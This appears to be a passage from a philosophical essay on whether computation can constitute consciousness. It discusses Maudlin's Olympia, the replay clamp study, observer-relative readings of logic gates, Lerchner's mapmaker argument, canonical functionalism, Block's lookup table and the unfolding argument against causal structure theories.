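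### Does Olympia run Klara's program?

Several philosophers have replied that Olympia doesn't carry out the computation that Klara does. Barnes (1991) argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that the input to a computation must be an active cause of the computing. In Klara, the water in a trough helps to determine what the machine does next. Olympia's arm moves on regardless of the water, so by Barnes's condition Olympia isn't computing, and the theory doesn't imply that it has a toothache, with or without the copies.

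The water in a full trough holds the float up after the latch opens. If it didn't, the float would drop and a copy of Klara would start. Barnes's condition therefore works only if preventing a change in this way doesn't count as actively causing the arm to continue.

Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, accepts that Olympia computes but classes it as one of Turing's "O-machines", which can get some of their answers from an outside source, called an oracle, instead of working them out. Klein identifies a machine's basic operations by where one could intervene. Altering Klara's reading of a trough, for example, would change its next step, but Olympia's arm takes no reading to alter. A theory on which Klara's kind of computation is sufficient for a toothache would therefore imply nothing about whether Olympia has one. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin misunderstands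 the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

Maudlin could accept much of this. He says that a functionalist who cares about how a system produces its behavior should ignore the idle copies, and he finds that verdict far more plausible than the computational one. The replies save the computational theory by bringing it closer to this kind of functionalism. Chalmers's separate parts also give the theory some protection. If the relevant automaton had many interacting parts, Olympia wouldn't implement it, because a single arm would be standing in for all of them.

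### The replay study

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a case in which the parts stay in place and keep affecting one another. They simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs from an artificial eye. Green light switched on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one input, and a single neuron fired.

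They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and then replayed the recording through a simulated *voltage clamp*, a common laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | What the clamp adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | off | all five | nothing |
| None | on | all five | current to replace both inputs |
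| Red | on | all five | current to replace the missing input |
| Green | on | all five | nothing |

With the clamp on, the neurons fire the same way whatever the light, so the network no longer distinguishes green from other colors. On the usual functionalist view, its computation has changed or disappeared. But when the light is green, the clamp injects no current, and the neurons excite one another exactly as they would without it. If the computation made the network experience green, then the clamp has altered or ended that experience without injecting any current. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because in this case it removes only what would have happened under a different light.

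They contrast the clamp with glasses that turn everything green. The glasses also ensure that the neurons always respond as they do to green light, but the glasses leave the computation in the visual cortex intact, so a functionalist has no reason to think they affect the experience of green.

Gidon and colleagues use five simulated neurons as a placeholder for whatever computation the reader thinks an experience consists in, so nobody has to believe that these five are conscious. The simulation shows that a clamp can be idle while ruling out every alternative, but this already follows from the clamp's design. It provides no evidence about experience, so the argument still rests on the intuition that an idle device can't matter. Living neurons are also noisy, and Gidon and colleagues say that a replay in real tissue would have to cancel the present noise and restore the recorded noise. The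 clamp would then inject current even under green light, so it may never be perfectly idle in a brain.

Even so, the case avoids the replies to Maudlin. The light actively causes the neurons to fire, as Barnes requires, and no arm replaces the network. One answer is that the clamp does make a difference. Gidon and colleagues argue that, in terms of a Turing machine, the clamp becomes part of the machine and changes its rules. They add that integrated information theory has the same odd consequence, because it measures what a system could do as well as what it is doing. They don't regard this as a formal challenge to the theory, since on its account the clamp changes what the system is. A functionalist could similarly say that the clamp changes the system's organization, but would have to accept that an idle device can end an experience.

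A better answer ties the computation to the dispositions of the active parts. The clamp would override the neurons' responses without changing how the neurons themselves tend to respond to their inputs, much as packing can keep a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. On this view, the five neurons carry out the same computation whether the clamp is on or off. Olympia's arm, by contrast, has no tendency to respond to the troughs, so it doesn't carry out Klara's computation even with all the copies attached. Both results agree with Maudlin's assumption that the same activity brings the same experience.

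The rock is still excluded, because its halves have no tendency to respond to each other as X and Y do. But a defender of this view has to relax Chalmers's requirement that *every* transition hold. Otherwise, cutting one unused connection in a brain could still end an experience, as in Maudlin's case of the two recordings. The defender then has to say how many unused transitions can fail before a system stops carrying out the computation. They can't all be allowed to fail, because then a trace would be enough, and the rock has one.

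## When several computational descriptions fit the same device

A program can predict where the Earth will be next spring. It stores the planet's position and velocity as numbers. For each hour of the journey, it calculates the Sun's pull, changes the velocity by about 21 meters per second toward the Sun, and moves the position by about 107,000 kilometers. The Earth has no part that stores these numbers, and it doesn't calculate the pull before it moves. If a programmer shortens the steps from an hour to a minute, the program goes through 60 times as many states to reach the same date, but the Earth's motion doesn't change.

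The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that computers can model rocks, rivers and ecosystems, but it doesn't follow that these things compute. The same caution applies to brains. Much of the evidence for computational correlates consists of models that predict what people do, such as Mathis and Mozer's network, which reproduced the pattern in people's decision times. But accurate prediction doesn't show that a system carries out a model's steps. One program could calculate the Earth's position hour by hour, and another could use the formula for its elliptical path. Both could be equally accurate, although the Earth goes through neither program's steps. To show that a brain carries out a model's computation, we need evidence that the model's variables correspond to brain states, and that those states affect one another as the variables do. In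 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver made this kind of correspondence a condition for explanatory models in neuroscience.

On Chalmers's definition of implementation, the solar system carries out some computations, because its causal structure matches that of some automaton. But it need not carry out the steps of the program that simulates its orbits. That program calculates the gravitational pull before it updates the velocity, and nothing in the solar system corresponds to the moment between those two steps.

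Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, instead define computing by how a system is used. As Ma and Kanai describe the definition, computing means using a physical system to model something abstract, which requires someone or something to encode the question and decode the answer. A planet that isn't used this way computes nothing. But a brain would then compute only if something encoded and decoded its states, and a theory of consciousness would have to identify that user without assuming it is already conscious.

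### One gate, two functions

Even when a device has distinct states that really affect one another, it may be unclear which computation it carries out. For example, an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire might output 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
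| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If the meanings are swapped, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Chalmers's reply to Putnam doesn't rule out either reading, because both hold for every possible input and give each wire its own state.

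*From Maps to Metabolism* uses this gate to argue that what a device computes always depends on an observer's code, and that computational structure therefore can't be the basis of consciousness. It concedes that fewer readings fit as a circuit grows. If each of the gate's three wires can have its own code, there are eight readings, but once the output feeds a second gate, the code on that wire has to work for both gates. An observer can still always reverse the code on every wire at once, which swaps AND and OR throughout the circuit. This reversal doesn't change what some circuits compute. For example, a gate whose output is at 5 volts when at least two of its three inputs are at 5 volts computes the majority whether 5 volts means 1 or 0.

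The paper presents the gate as an illustration of the account Spencer, Roesch and colleagues (2013) give in *Abstract Platforms of Computation*. That account is milder, and it contains neither the two readings nor any conclusion about consciousness. Spencer and colleagues hold that people compute by constraining a physical process and giving its states a meaning. The maker of a sundial, for example, places a pointer and a marked face so that the shadow shows the time, and engineers arrange circuits so that 5 volts can count as a 1. Those meanings have to stay fixed, and the object itself has to do the work, so on their view Searle's wall doesn't run a word processor.

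Spencer and colleagues add that the observer who gives the states their meaning could be another machine, or another layer of the same computer, rather than a person. The argument that a constituent of consciousness can't depend on an observer applied only to descriptions given by others. If one part of a brain can be the "observer" of another, a computation could be relative to an observer and still belong to the brain as a whole. But such an observer only responds to the states and doesn't have to describe or understand anything.

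### The mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Google DeepMind researcher Lerchner (2026) argues for a stronger conclusion: computation can't produce consciousness because there is no computation until a conscious being creates it.

Lerchner distinguishes discretization, in which a transistor settles at 5 volts because of its physics, from alphabetization, the further act of counting that state as a "1", one of a fixed set of symbols. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, but it disappears from the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner argues that nothing in the physics makes them the same, so an agent, whom he calls the "mapmaker", has to treat them as the same. The mapmaker also needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and Lerchner thinks one can form a concept such as red only by having experiences and extracting what they share.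 He concludes that the right order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation, and that explaining consciousness by computation is circular because computation already requires a conscious mapmaker.

To show that a device's physics does not determine which computation it performs, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one code the series is a melody, under another the same melody backward, and under a third a stream of stock prices. For instance, voltages of 1, 2 and 3 could stand for the notes C, D and E, or for E, D and C.

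This example is weaker than the gate because it involves only one series of states, like Putnam's rock. A music player and a price recorder might go through the same voltages one morning, but pressing pause would affect only the player, and a sudden fall in the market would affect only the recorder. As Ma and Kanai reply, what a mechanism would do under other conditions narrows down what it computes.

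The grouping of voltages is also less arbitrary than Lerchner suggests. If the next transistor switches on at 2.5 volts, 2.0 and 2.1 volts both leave it off, whether or not anyone groups them. Ma and Kanai accept that engineers choose where "high" begins, but add that the device determines what a voltage in that range does, such as opening a gate or changing a stored value.

Lerchner's reordering also depends on the assumption that the states of a computation are concepts. Planets followed nearly elliptical paths before anyone had the concept of an ellipse, and patterns of influence could likewise have existed in brains before anyone had a concept of them. Lerchner could answer that such a pattern isn't a computation until someone assigns symbols to it. As with Searle, much of the disagreement would then be about the word "computation". Lerchner doesn't limit consciousness to living things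 either, but says that if an artificial system were conscious, this would be because of its physical constitution, not the program it ran.

### Relabeling and regrouping

The two readings of the gate distinguish the same two voltages and differ only in how they label them. Other devices allow readings that group the states differently. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium in every other case. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, it computes OR. Each reading ignores a distinction that the other uses, so they differ in more than their labels.

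The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini tries to settle such cases without appealing to meaning. On his *mechanistic account*, computing systems are mechanisms, and computation does not presuppose representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a mechanism has organized parts with functions, as a digestive system does. It computes if its function is to process states according to a rule that depends on the differences between those states and not on what they are made of. Rocks and hurricanes don't compute on this account, because their parts have no functions.

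One can then tell what the three-level gate computes from what its output does in the larger mechanism. If the output drives a motor that starts only at the high level, the difference between low and medium does not affect the motor, and the gate serves as an AND gate. If it lights a lamp at medium or above, the gate serves as an OR gate. If it drives both, the gate serves as both. The two-level gate does not require this step. One of its voltages appears at the output only when it is present at both inputs, and on this account, calling the voltages "1" and "0" adds nothing to that description.

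So what a part computes depends on what it is connected to. A computational theory of consciousness can probably accept this, as long as the connections lie within the system. It has more trouble with the idea of a function. According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, Marcin Miłkowski, another supporter of the mechanistic account, bases the functions of evolved mechanisms on natural selection. If all functions came from selection, an exact copy of your brain that formed by chance would compute nothing, and a computational theory would imply that it had no experience. If the functions of machines come from their designers' intentions, whether a machine is conscious might depend on what its designers wanted.

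Malfunctions raise a related problem. When a broken calculator gives a wrong answer, we can say on the mechanistic account that it has failed to compute the right function, whereas on Chalmers's causal account it has correctly carried out some other computation. The mechanistic description suits calculators better, but it may not suit experience. During a migraine, disturbed activity in the visual cortex can make people see shimmering zigzag lines, and they really do have that experience. A computational theory would have to explain it by what the disturbed cortex was doing, whether or not the cortex was supposed to do it.

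Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects to requiring that a computation not depend on its material. He argues that on one reading of this requirement, too many things compute, and on the other, neural computation doesn't count as computation. The second result would be a particular problem for anyone looking for computational correlates of consciousness in the brain.

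*From Maps to Metabolism* objects that the mechanistic account still depends on an observer. If a brain and a machine carry out the same computation, that computation is an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. Even a model that meets Kaplan and Craver's condition is a description that someone has matched to a mechanism. But people also decide what "magnet" means, and that decision doesn't make any piece of metal attract iron. Ma and Kanai make a similar point about the heart, which exists whether people describe it as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator.

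### A stricter mapping

In 2024, Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed another way to exclude unwanted computational descriptions. Their *robust mapping* has three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Separate parts of the system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation. The physical transitions must match the computational ones. And every physical state that counts as a given computational state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as that computational state does.

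The last condition is the strictest. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms one degree at a time, and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1. The rock then matches a device that alternates between 0 and 1. But the mapping fails the condition, because the third temperature shows that this is the second 0, while the symbol "0" alone doesn't. The same reasoning seems to exclude Chalmers's notebook, which mimicked the odd-and-even machine by recording every input, because an entry of "101" records the whole series of inputs, while the state E shows only that the number of 1s was even.

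Robust mapping also appears to exclude both readings of the three-level gate. On the AND reading, low and medium outputs both count as 0, so an output of 0 doesn't show whether one of the inputs was 1, although a low output would show that neither was. The OR reading fails in the same way because it counts medium and high outputs both as 1. A description that distinguishes all three levels would pass.

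The original gate can still be read in two ways. Under either code, each voltage stands for one symbol, so the voltage and the symbol are equally informative. The conditions therefore limit how one may group a device's states, but they don't determine which symbol each group stands for.

A drawback for a theory of consciousness may be that few simple descriptions of a brain meet the requirement of intrinsic realization. A neuron that has just fired is briefly harder to set off again. If a description classifies neurons only as firing or silent, knowing how recently a silent neuron fired would help predict what happens next, so the mapping would fail the requirement. One could add the neuron's recovery to the description, along with any other details that affect what happens next. But the more details a computation includes, the fewer materials can carry it out, and the less it differs from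 a neural correlate.

### Letting content decide

Supporters of the *semantic account* argue that what a device's states represent has to determine which computation it performs, since one device can run different automata at the same time, even through the same physical properties. Shagrir defends a version of this view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, and that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks don't compute because they lack them.

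Suppose the three-level gate's two inputs come from sensors on two elevator doors. High means the door is fully closed, while low and medium both mean it isn't. The elevator can move only when the gate's output is high. Given these contents, the AND reading applies, and the gate determines whether both doors are closed.

Content is less helpful for the two-level gate. If 5 volts means "closed" and 0 volts means "open", the output is at 5 volts when both doors are closed, which is AND, and at 0 volts when at least one door is open, which is OR. The two descriptions state the same fact about the doors. Choosing between them would also require a reason to treat "closed" rather than "open" as the positive answer.

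The semantic account must also explain where content comes from. Some philosophers think that we assign content to a system only because doing so helps us explain and predict what it does. If so, computations that depend on content also depend on an observer, and the argument for intrinsic realization excludes them. Others hold that content is real and comes at least partly from the system's relations to its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different substance that looks just like it. On this view, their computational states differ because they represent different substances. If experience consisted in those states, two physically identical brains could have different experiences because of a chemical difference in their surroundings that neither could detect.

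One can avoid this result by using only contents that physically identical systems share. Frances Egan, for example, proposes mathematical contents, the mathematical functions and objects that a computational theory assigns to a system. But AND and OR are different mathematical functions, and one could assign either to the gate, so we still need to explain what makes one assignment correct.

Lerchner also objects that a gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch in the same way if the voltage represented nothing. If a constituent of an experience has to make a difference to it, content seems unlikely to be one. A supporter of the semantic account could answer that content explains why the gate is there, because the engineers installed the gate to keep track of the doors. Content would then have affected how the device came about, but the gate would work the same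 way now without it.

### What AND and OR have in common

It may be a mistake to ask whether the gate *really* computes AND or OR. On both readings, the gate outputs one of its two states only when both inputs are in that state, and otherwise outputs the other. Ma and Kanai compare such a pattern to a triangle drawn on a pair of axes. Swapping the axes changes the coordinates of the triangle's corners, but not its angles or the proportions of its sides. They require any computation that helps constitute consciousness to stay the same in this way when one relabels the system's states, and they turn this requirement into a formal criterion.

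On this reply, an observer does decide whether to call the gate "AND" or "OR", but the gate's response to each pair of voltages doesn't depend on that decision. Someone who thinks you experience a red ball when your brain computes "red AND round" would then have to restate the theory without AND, in terms of which brain states affect which others, and how.

It is harder to recover what an experience is *of*. In the earlier example, 67 spikes a second meant a 67% chance of rain in one group of cells and a 33% chance in another. If the second group uses the reverse code, the two groups could have the same structure in isolation. Any difference in what they represent would have to come from their connections, such as whether rain or dry weather makes the cells fire faster, and whether faster firing makes the person pick up an umbrella. A theory based on shared structure therefore has to include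 enough of the surrounding system to distinguish the two groups.

Some structures leave no way to tell their states apart. In the majority gate, the two voltages have the same role, so exchanging them everywhere leaves the pattern unchanged. If one state of such a system went with seeing red and the other with seeing green, nothing in the structure would explain which went with which. A larger structure might explain it if the relations between its states were as uneven as the similarities between colors. Chalmers suggested matching those similarities to relations between brain states.

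The gate with three levels presents a different problem, because its AND and OR readings don't share a pattern of 0s and 1s. Both are based on the full table with three voltages. Using that table avoids the choice between readings, but the choice returns if each level covers a range of voltages with slightly different effects. Always moving to the finer description would eventually mean describing individual electrons, and almost nothing but a brain would then have a brain's structure. To allow that other materials could carry out the computation, a theory needs a reason to stop at a coarser grain that doesn't depend on an observer's convenience.

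## Why matching inputs and outputs is not enough

We can choose a grain, or level of detail, without appealing to convenience by keeping only the differences between states that could ever affect what the system does. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) propose that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about the structure that remains. In their example, an elevator controller can store "doors open at floor 3, request from floor 7" in either of two memory registers. If every button press and every delay would have the same result whichever register it used, the controller is in the same functional state in both cases.

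### Merging states with the same future

Let *w* be any series of future inputs, including none at all, and let *b*(*x*, *w*) be the system's output if it starts in state *x* and then receives *w*. Two states *x* and *y* are equivalent if

*b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every *w*.

A system's *canonical structure* consists of the states it can reach, with equivalent states merged. Each input still takes a merged state to exactly one next state. If *x* and *y* produce the same outputs for every future input sequence, they do so for every sequence that begins with a 1, so the states that follow them after a 1 are also equivalent.

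In the odd-and-even machine, E and O stay separate because they go with different reports, "even" and "odd", without any further input. Kanai and Ma describe a four-state version that also tracks whether the number of 0s is odd or even. This never affects its reports, so its states merge in pairs, leaving E and O.

Now suppose a device looks up its report in a table instead of keeping a count. The table has an entry for every series of inputs the device might have received, which makes 15 entries for up to three inputs.

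| Inputs so far | Histories with the entry "even" | Histories with the entry "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no inputs) | |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| Three | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

The device's state is its place in the table. After the inputs 1 and 0 it is at "10", and another 1 takes it to "101". The places "10" and "001" are equivalent because both give the report "odd" and would lead to the same reports after any further inputs. A table with only 15 entries has none for a fourth input, but if the table continued without limit, all its places would merge into two states, with the same transitions as E and O. A relay can do the same task with two positions, while a table for up to 100 inputs would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, but the canonical structure is the same.

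Kanai and Ma prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behavior have the same canonical structure, because one can construct that structure from the behavior alone. The construction determines, for each history, how the system would respond to every possible future input. In this case there are only two patterns of response, E and O. After an even number of 1s, the system will correctly report whether the number of 1s still to come is odd or even (E), and after an odd number it will report the opposite (O). The construction is standard in automata theory, and Kanai and Ma claim only that its use in theories of consciousness is new.

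### What the boundary leaves out

This criterion doesn't depend on what an observer calls the internal states, because swapping the names "E" and "O" doesn't change which states merge.

Someone still has to specify the inputs and outputs. If you add a second lamp to the four-state machine to show whether the number of 0s is odd or even, all four states become distinct, although the lamp doesn't change how the machine keeps track. Kanai and Ma accept this, and say that a theory of consciousness has to justify its choice of inputs, outputs and time scale, and that the system itself determines the structure only after this choice.

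If the senses are the inputs and the muscles are the outputs, a disconnected hemisphere has no outputs. No future output can distinguish its states, so the criterion merges them all into one, even though such a hemisphere may be an island of awareness. If consciousness depended only on this structure, the hemisphere could not be conscious at one time and unconscious at another, whatever its cells were doing. The criterion also ignores the stability of representations, the broadcasting of information and the other proposed correlates, except where they affect behavior. A device without any of them would count as equivalent to one that had them, as long as the two behaved in the same way.

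### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Block used a lookup table to argue that behavior isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. Nobody could tell it from an intelligent person within the hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who had written the conversations.

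Block was writing about intelligence, but a table that reproduced all of a person's behavior would raise the same problem for consciousness. The table is a harder case than the strip of paper printed with the odd-and-even machine's reports, because it would also have responded correctly to inputs that never came. It would need far too many entries to exist in practice, but it is still a problem for a theory that claims to cover every possible system.

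In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma distinguish two kinds of table. A table that lists an output for each *present* input has no memory, so it can't do the odd-and-even task, where the correct response to a 1 is "odd" or "even" depending on the earlier inputs. A table that covers every possible *history* of inputs has the right canonical structure. If that structure settles whether a system is conscious, a table with the same structure as a conscious person is also conscious. Anyone who denies that the table is conscious has to name something else that consciousness requires. Kanai and Ma do not say that such a table would be conscious.

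### Adding the inside

In their paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma name a further requirement. They now regard canonical structure as incomplete, because it treats the whole system as a black box. Their *mechanism-enriched* structure also takes account of what happens inside. Let *r*(*x*, *a*, *w*, *J*) be the series of values that a set of parts *J* would go through if the system started in state *x*, received the inputs *w*, and underwent the intervention *a*. Two states merge only if

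*r*(*x*, *a*, *w*, *J*) = *r*(*y*, *a*, *w*, *J*) for every *a*, *w* and *J*.

If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only readout is the system's output, this reduces to the earlier criterion.

Their example has two parts, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, X takes the old value of Y. Y takes the old value of X if the input is 0, and the opposite value if the input is 1. The output is X. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If an experimenter now holds Y at 1, the output is 1 from the next step on, whatever the input.

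| System | What corresponds to Y | How to hold Y at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | one register, rewritten at every step | hold that register |
| Unfolded circuit | a new component for every step | set each remaining component separately |
| Lookup table | no separate part | no part to hold |
| Recording of one run | no separate part | no part to hold |

The recurrent machine, the unfolded circuit and the table give the same outputs for any series of inputs that the circuit is long enough to handle. The recording gives the right outputs for only one series. By the enriched criterion, only the recurrent machine has the structure of the original system.

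The case against the table depends on a requirement for separate parts, much like the one Chalmers used against the rock. Kanai and Ma object that any match between places in the table and values of Y comes from an interpreter. But Y always determines the next output, so one can sort the places by the output that the next step will produce. Moving the device from a place in one group to a suitable place in the other would then have the same effect as changing Y. The table still lacks a separate part that one can hold fixed while the rest keeps running.

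Another difficulty is that only "admissible" interventions and readouts count, meaning those that belong to the system's own physical organization. If heating a part until it melts is admissible, a relay and a tipping bucket of water will never match, but if only ordinary inputs are admissible, the lookup table qualifies again. Kanai and Ma leave open which grain is relevant. They have worked out the construction only for systems that have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps without randomness.

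### The unfolding argument

Adding internal differences assumes that they can matter even when behavior doesn't reveal them. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no scientific theory of consciousness can rely on such differences. In a *feedforward* network, signals travel in only one direction, while in a *recurrent* network they also loop back. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual areas is unconscious, and we see something consciously when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory also implies that a purely feedforward system is never conscious. Doerig and colleagues call both "causal structure theories" because they tie consciousness to how a system's parts interact, not to the function the system performs.

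Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
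4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the unfolded system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can show whether they are right, and their only reason for denying it is the theory itself.

The mathematics behind premise 2 is well established. With enough neurons, both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Supporters of integrated information theory agree, and *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of the theory, makes the point for computations with a limited number of steps. The limit is necessary because signals in a feedforward chain eventually reach the end. A relay can track odd and even indefinitely, while a chain of 100 gates can handle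 only 100 inputs. But a human life is also limited, so a large enough feedforward system could in principle match a person's behavior.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example with four noisy units. In the recurrent version, each unit computes whether the other three contain an odd or even number of 1s, with a reliability between 78% and 85%. After two steps, the other units' starting values have each reached the first unit by two routes that cancel out, so only the first unit's own starting value still affects it. The unit matches that value about 57.8% of the time. In the feedforward version, a chain of units copies a value with about 69.7% reliability per link, so after two links the result also matches the starting value about 57.8% of the time. The relation between this input and output is identical in both networks from every starting state, but the measure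 of integration is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the feedforward one.

On this theory, two systems may not be equivalent even if their overall internal states change in the same way. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three devices that each open a gate after eight coins. Their overall states go through the same sequence, but their parts affect one another differently. Two of the devices are equally integrated, but one has a much poorer structure of causes and effects and therefore, according to the theory, a poorer experience.

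Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the recurrent brain areas that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that they enjoy the sound of rain. A causal structure theory may imply that the patient's conscious experience of sound has changed or disappeared, but nothing the patient says or does could confirm it. Conversely, one can insert a highly integrated device into a feedforward network and then add more feedforward parts that undo its effect on the output. According to integrated information theory, the combined system could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

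Doerig and colleagues count magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as further inputs, so their argument also covers experiments that use them. One can build an unfolded system that gives the right report after every pulse. But it would need a special input for the pulses, whereas a pulse to the brain acts on tissue already involved in seeing. The two systems therefore match because the builder allowed for the pulses, not because the pulses affect corresponding parts of each system.

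### Evidence other than reports

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that critics have challenged the premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. One important reply is that internal evidence can count as well as reports. A blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), summarizes a published defense of integrated information theory that makes this reply. That defense starts from conscious experience and argues that it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing a person with a black box.

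Doctors once recognized diabetes by its symptoms, then discovered that it goes with high blood sugar, which they now use to diagnose it in people who have no symptoms. Researchers likewise validated the perturbational complexity index on other people before using it on unresponsive patients. Premise 4 rules out treating brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, but not after reports have established the connection.

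This reply justifies using internal evidence in other human beings, but it is weaker for unfolded systems. Recurrence and the abilities it supports normally occur together in healthy brains, so a correlation with reports can't show which of the two consciousness depends on. An unfolded system has the abilities without the recurrence. Doctors can wait to see whether a person with diabetes but no symptoms develops complications, but there is no comparable later evidence for an unfolded system. Doerig and colleagues accept that causal structure may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. They suggest that brains are recurrent because space in the skull is limited and recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons.

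*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, another reply, disputes premise 2 for brains that learn, arguing that a fixed feedforward network can't match a recurrent one whose connections change with experience. This excludes many simple substitutes. But if the system changes in separate steps and runs for a limited time, one can treat its connection strengths as part of its state and unfold them too. A table indexed by history would also cover the effects of learning, because it has a separate entry for each possible history.

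Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply to those who defend these theories by appealing to first-person experience. They argue that if a system could make the same reports whatever it experienced, or if it experienced nothing, then under integrated information theory experience has no effect on what we report, and we can't trust reports about it. But the theory's own assumptions about experience rest on such reports.

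If a person's experience *is* a certain causal structure, that structure may well cause the person's reports, even though something else would cause the same reports in an unfolded system. Similarly, smoke can set off a fire alarm even though a faulty wire can too. So it doesn't follow that experience has no effect. The worry about trust is more serious, because the unfolded system would claim to be conscious in the same words. A person who defends the theory therefore can't use those words as evidence of being the conscious one.

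### Every theory that looks inside

The same reasoning threatens theories that Doerig and colleagues want to protect. They say it doesn't apply to workspace theory because a feedforward network can also broadcast information, by copying it from layer to layer so that other processes can use it at any point. But a lookup table could produce the same reports without broadcasting anything, and if evidence about a system's internal workings doesn't count, no experiment could distinguish the table from the workspace either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* adds that nobody yet has a principled method for telling which input-output functions imply a workspace.

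Kleiner and Hoel (2020) turn this point into a general result in *Falsification and consciousness*. In a typical experiment, a theory *predicts* an experience from internal data such as brain scans, and the experimenter *infers* an experience from a report. A mismatch counts against the theory. Suppose a theory predicts that a system sees a cat only if it contains a certain pattern of activity. A person with the pattern says "I see a cat", and so does a machine without it. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, but the theory predicts it only in the person.

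Kleiner and Hoel call such a swap a *substitution*. To prove that substitutions exist for every possible report, they assume that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, and that internal data can vary while the report stays the same. For any report, one can then change the theory's prediction by changing only the internal data. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong. Their argument applies to most current theories, including workspace theory and higher-order theories.

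One could try to avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports. If a theory holds that people are conscious of exactly what they can report, its predictions can never conflict with their reports. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that when reports completely determine the internal data, a theory is either already false or impossible to test, because no conceivable result would add anything. The internal data must therefore depend on reports to some extent, but not completely.

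The first result, that "every inference is wrong", means only that for each report there is at least one possible system in which the inference fails. The words "I see a cat" could still be good evidence in people. A defender of a theory can therefore trust human reports and reject the same words from a lookup table, since we know how the table came to produce them.

Kleiner and Hoel object to limiting inferences to humans because we could then learn nothing from the behavior of an octopus in pain. This objection applies only to someone who gives the behavior of other animals no weight. We can take that behavior seriously and still give it less weight the more an animal's insides differ from ours. Kleiner and Hoel also object that stimulating a human brain might change the internal data without changing the report. This objection is fair, and such a case would test a theory.

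The scope of the results also depends on which systems a claim is meant to cover. Chalmers limited neural correlates to normally working brains, so a robot or a lookup table can't refute a claim about one. Integrated information theory is meant to apply to every physical system, so its supporters can't exclude robots and lookup tables in this way.

*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) argues that a broad class of functionalist theories avoids the problem in another way. If one machine can run a description of another and give the same outputs, these theories make compatible predictions for both, so swapping the machines produces no contradiction. But a theory that avoids the problem this way disregards much of the difference between the machines' internal workings, so it is less able to explain why a lookup table should be different.

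### What the argument leaves standing

The unfolding argument doesn't show that causal structure theories are false. That conclusion requires assuming that an unfolded system's reports are as trustworthy as a person's, which the theories deny. The argument also doesn't make the theories completely untestable. If people still reported seeing clear pictures after an experimenter had blocked all feedback to their visual areas, that would be strong evidence against recurrent processing theory. The missing synchrony in the Cogitate study also counted against integrated information theory.

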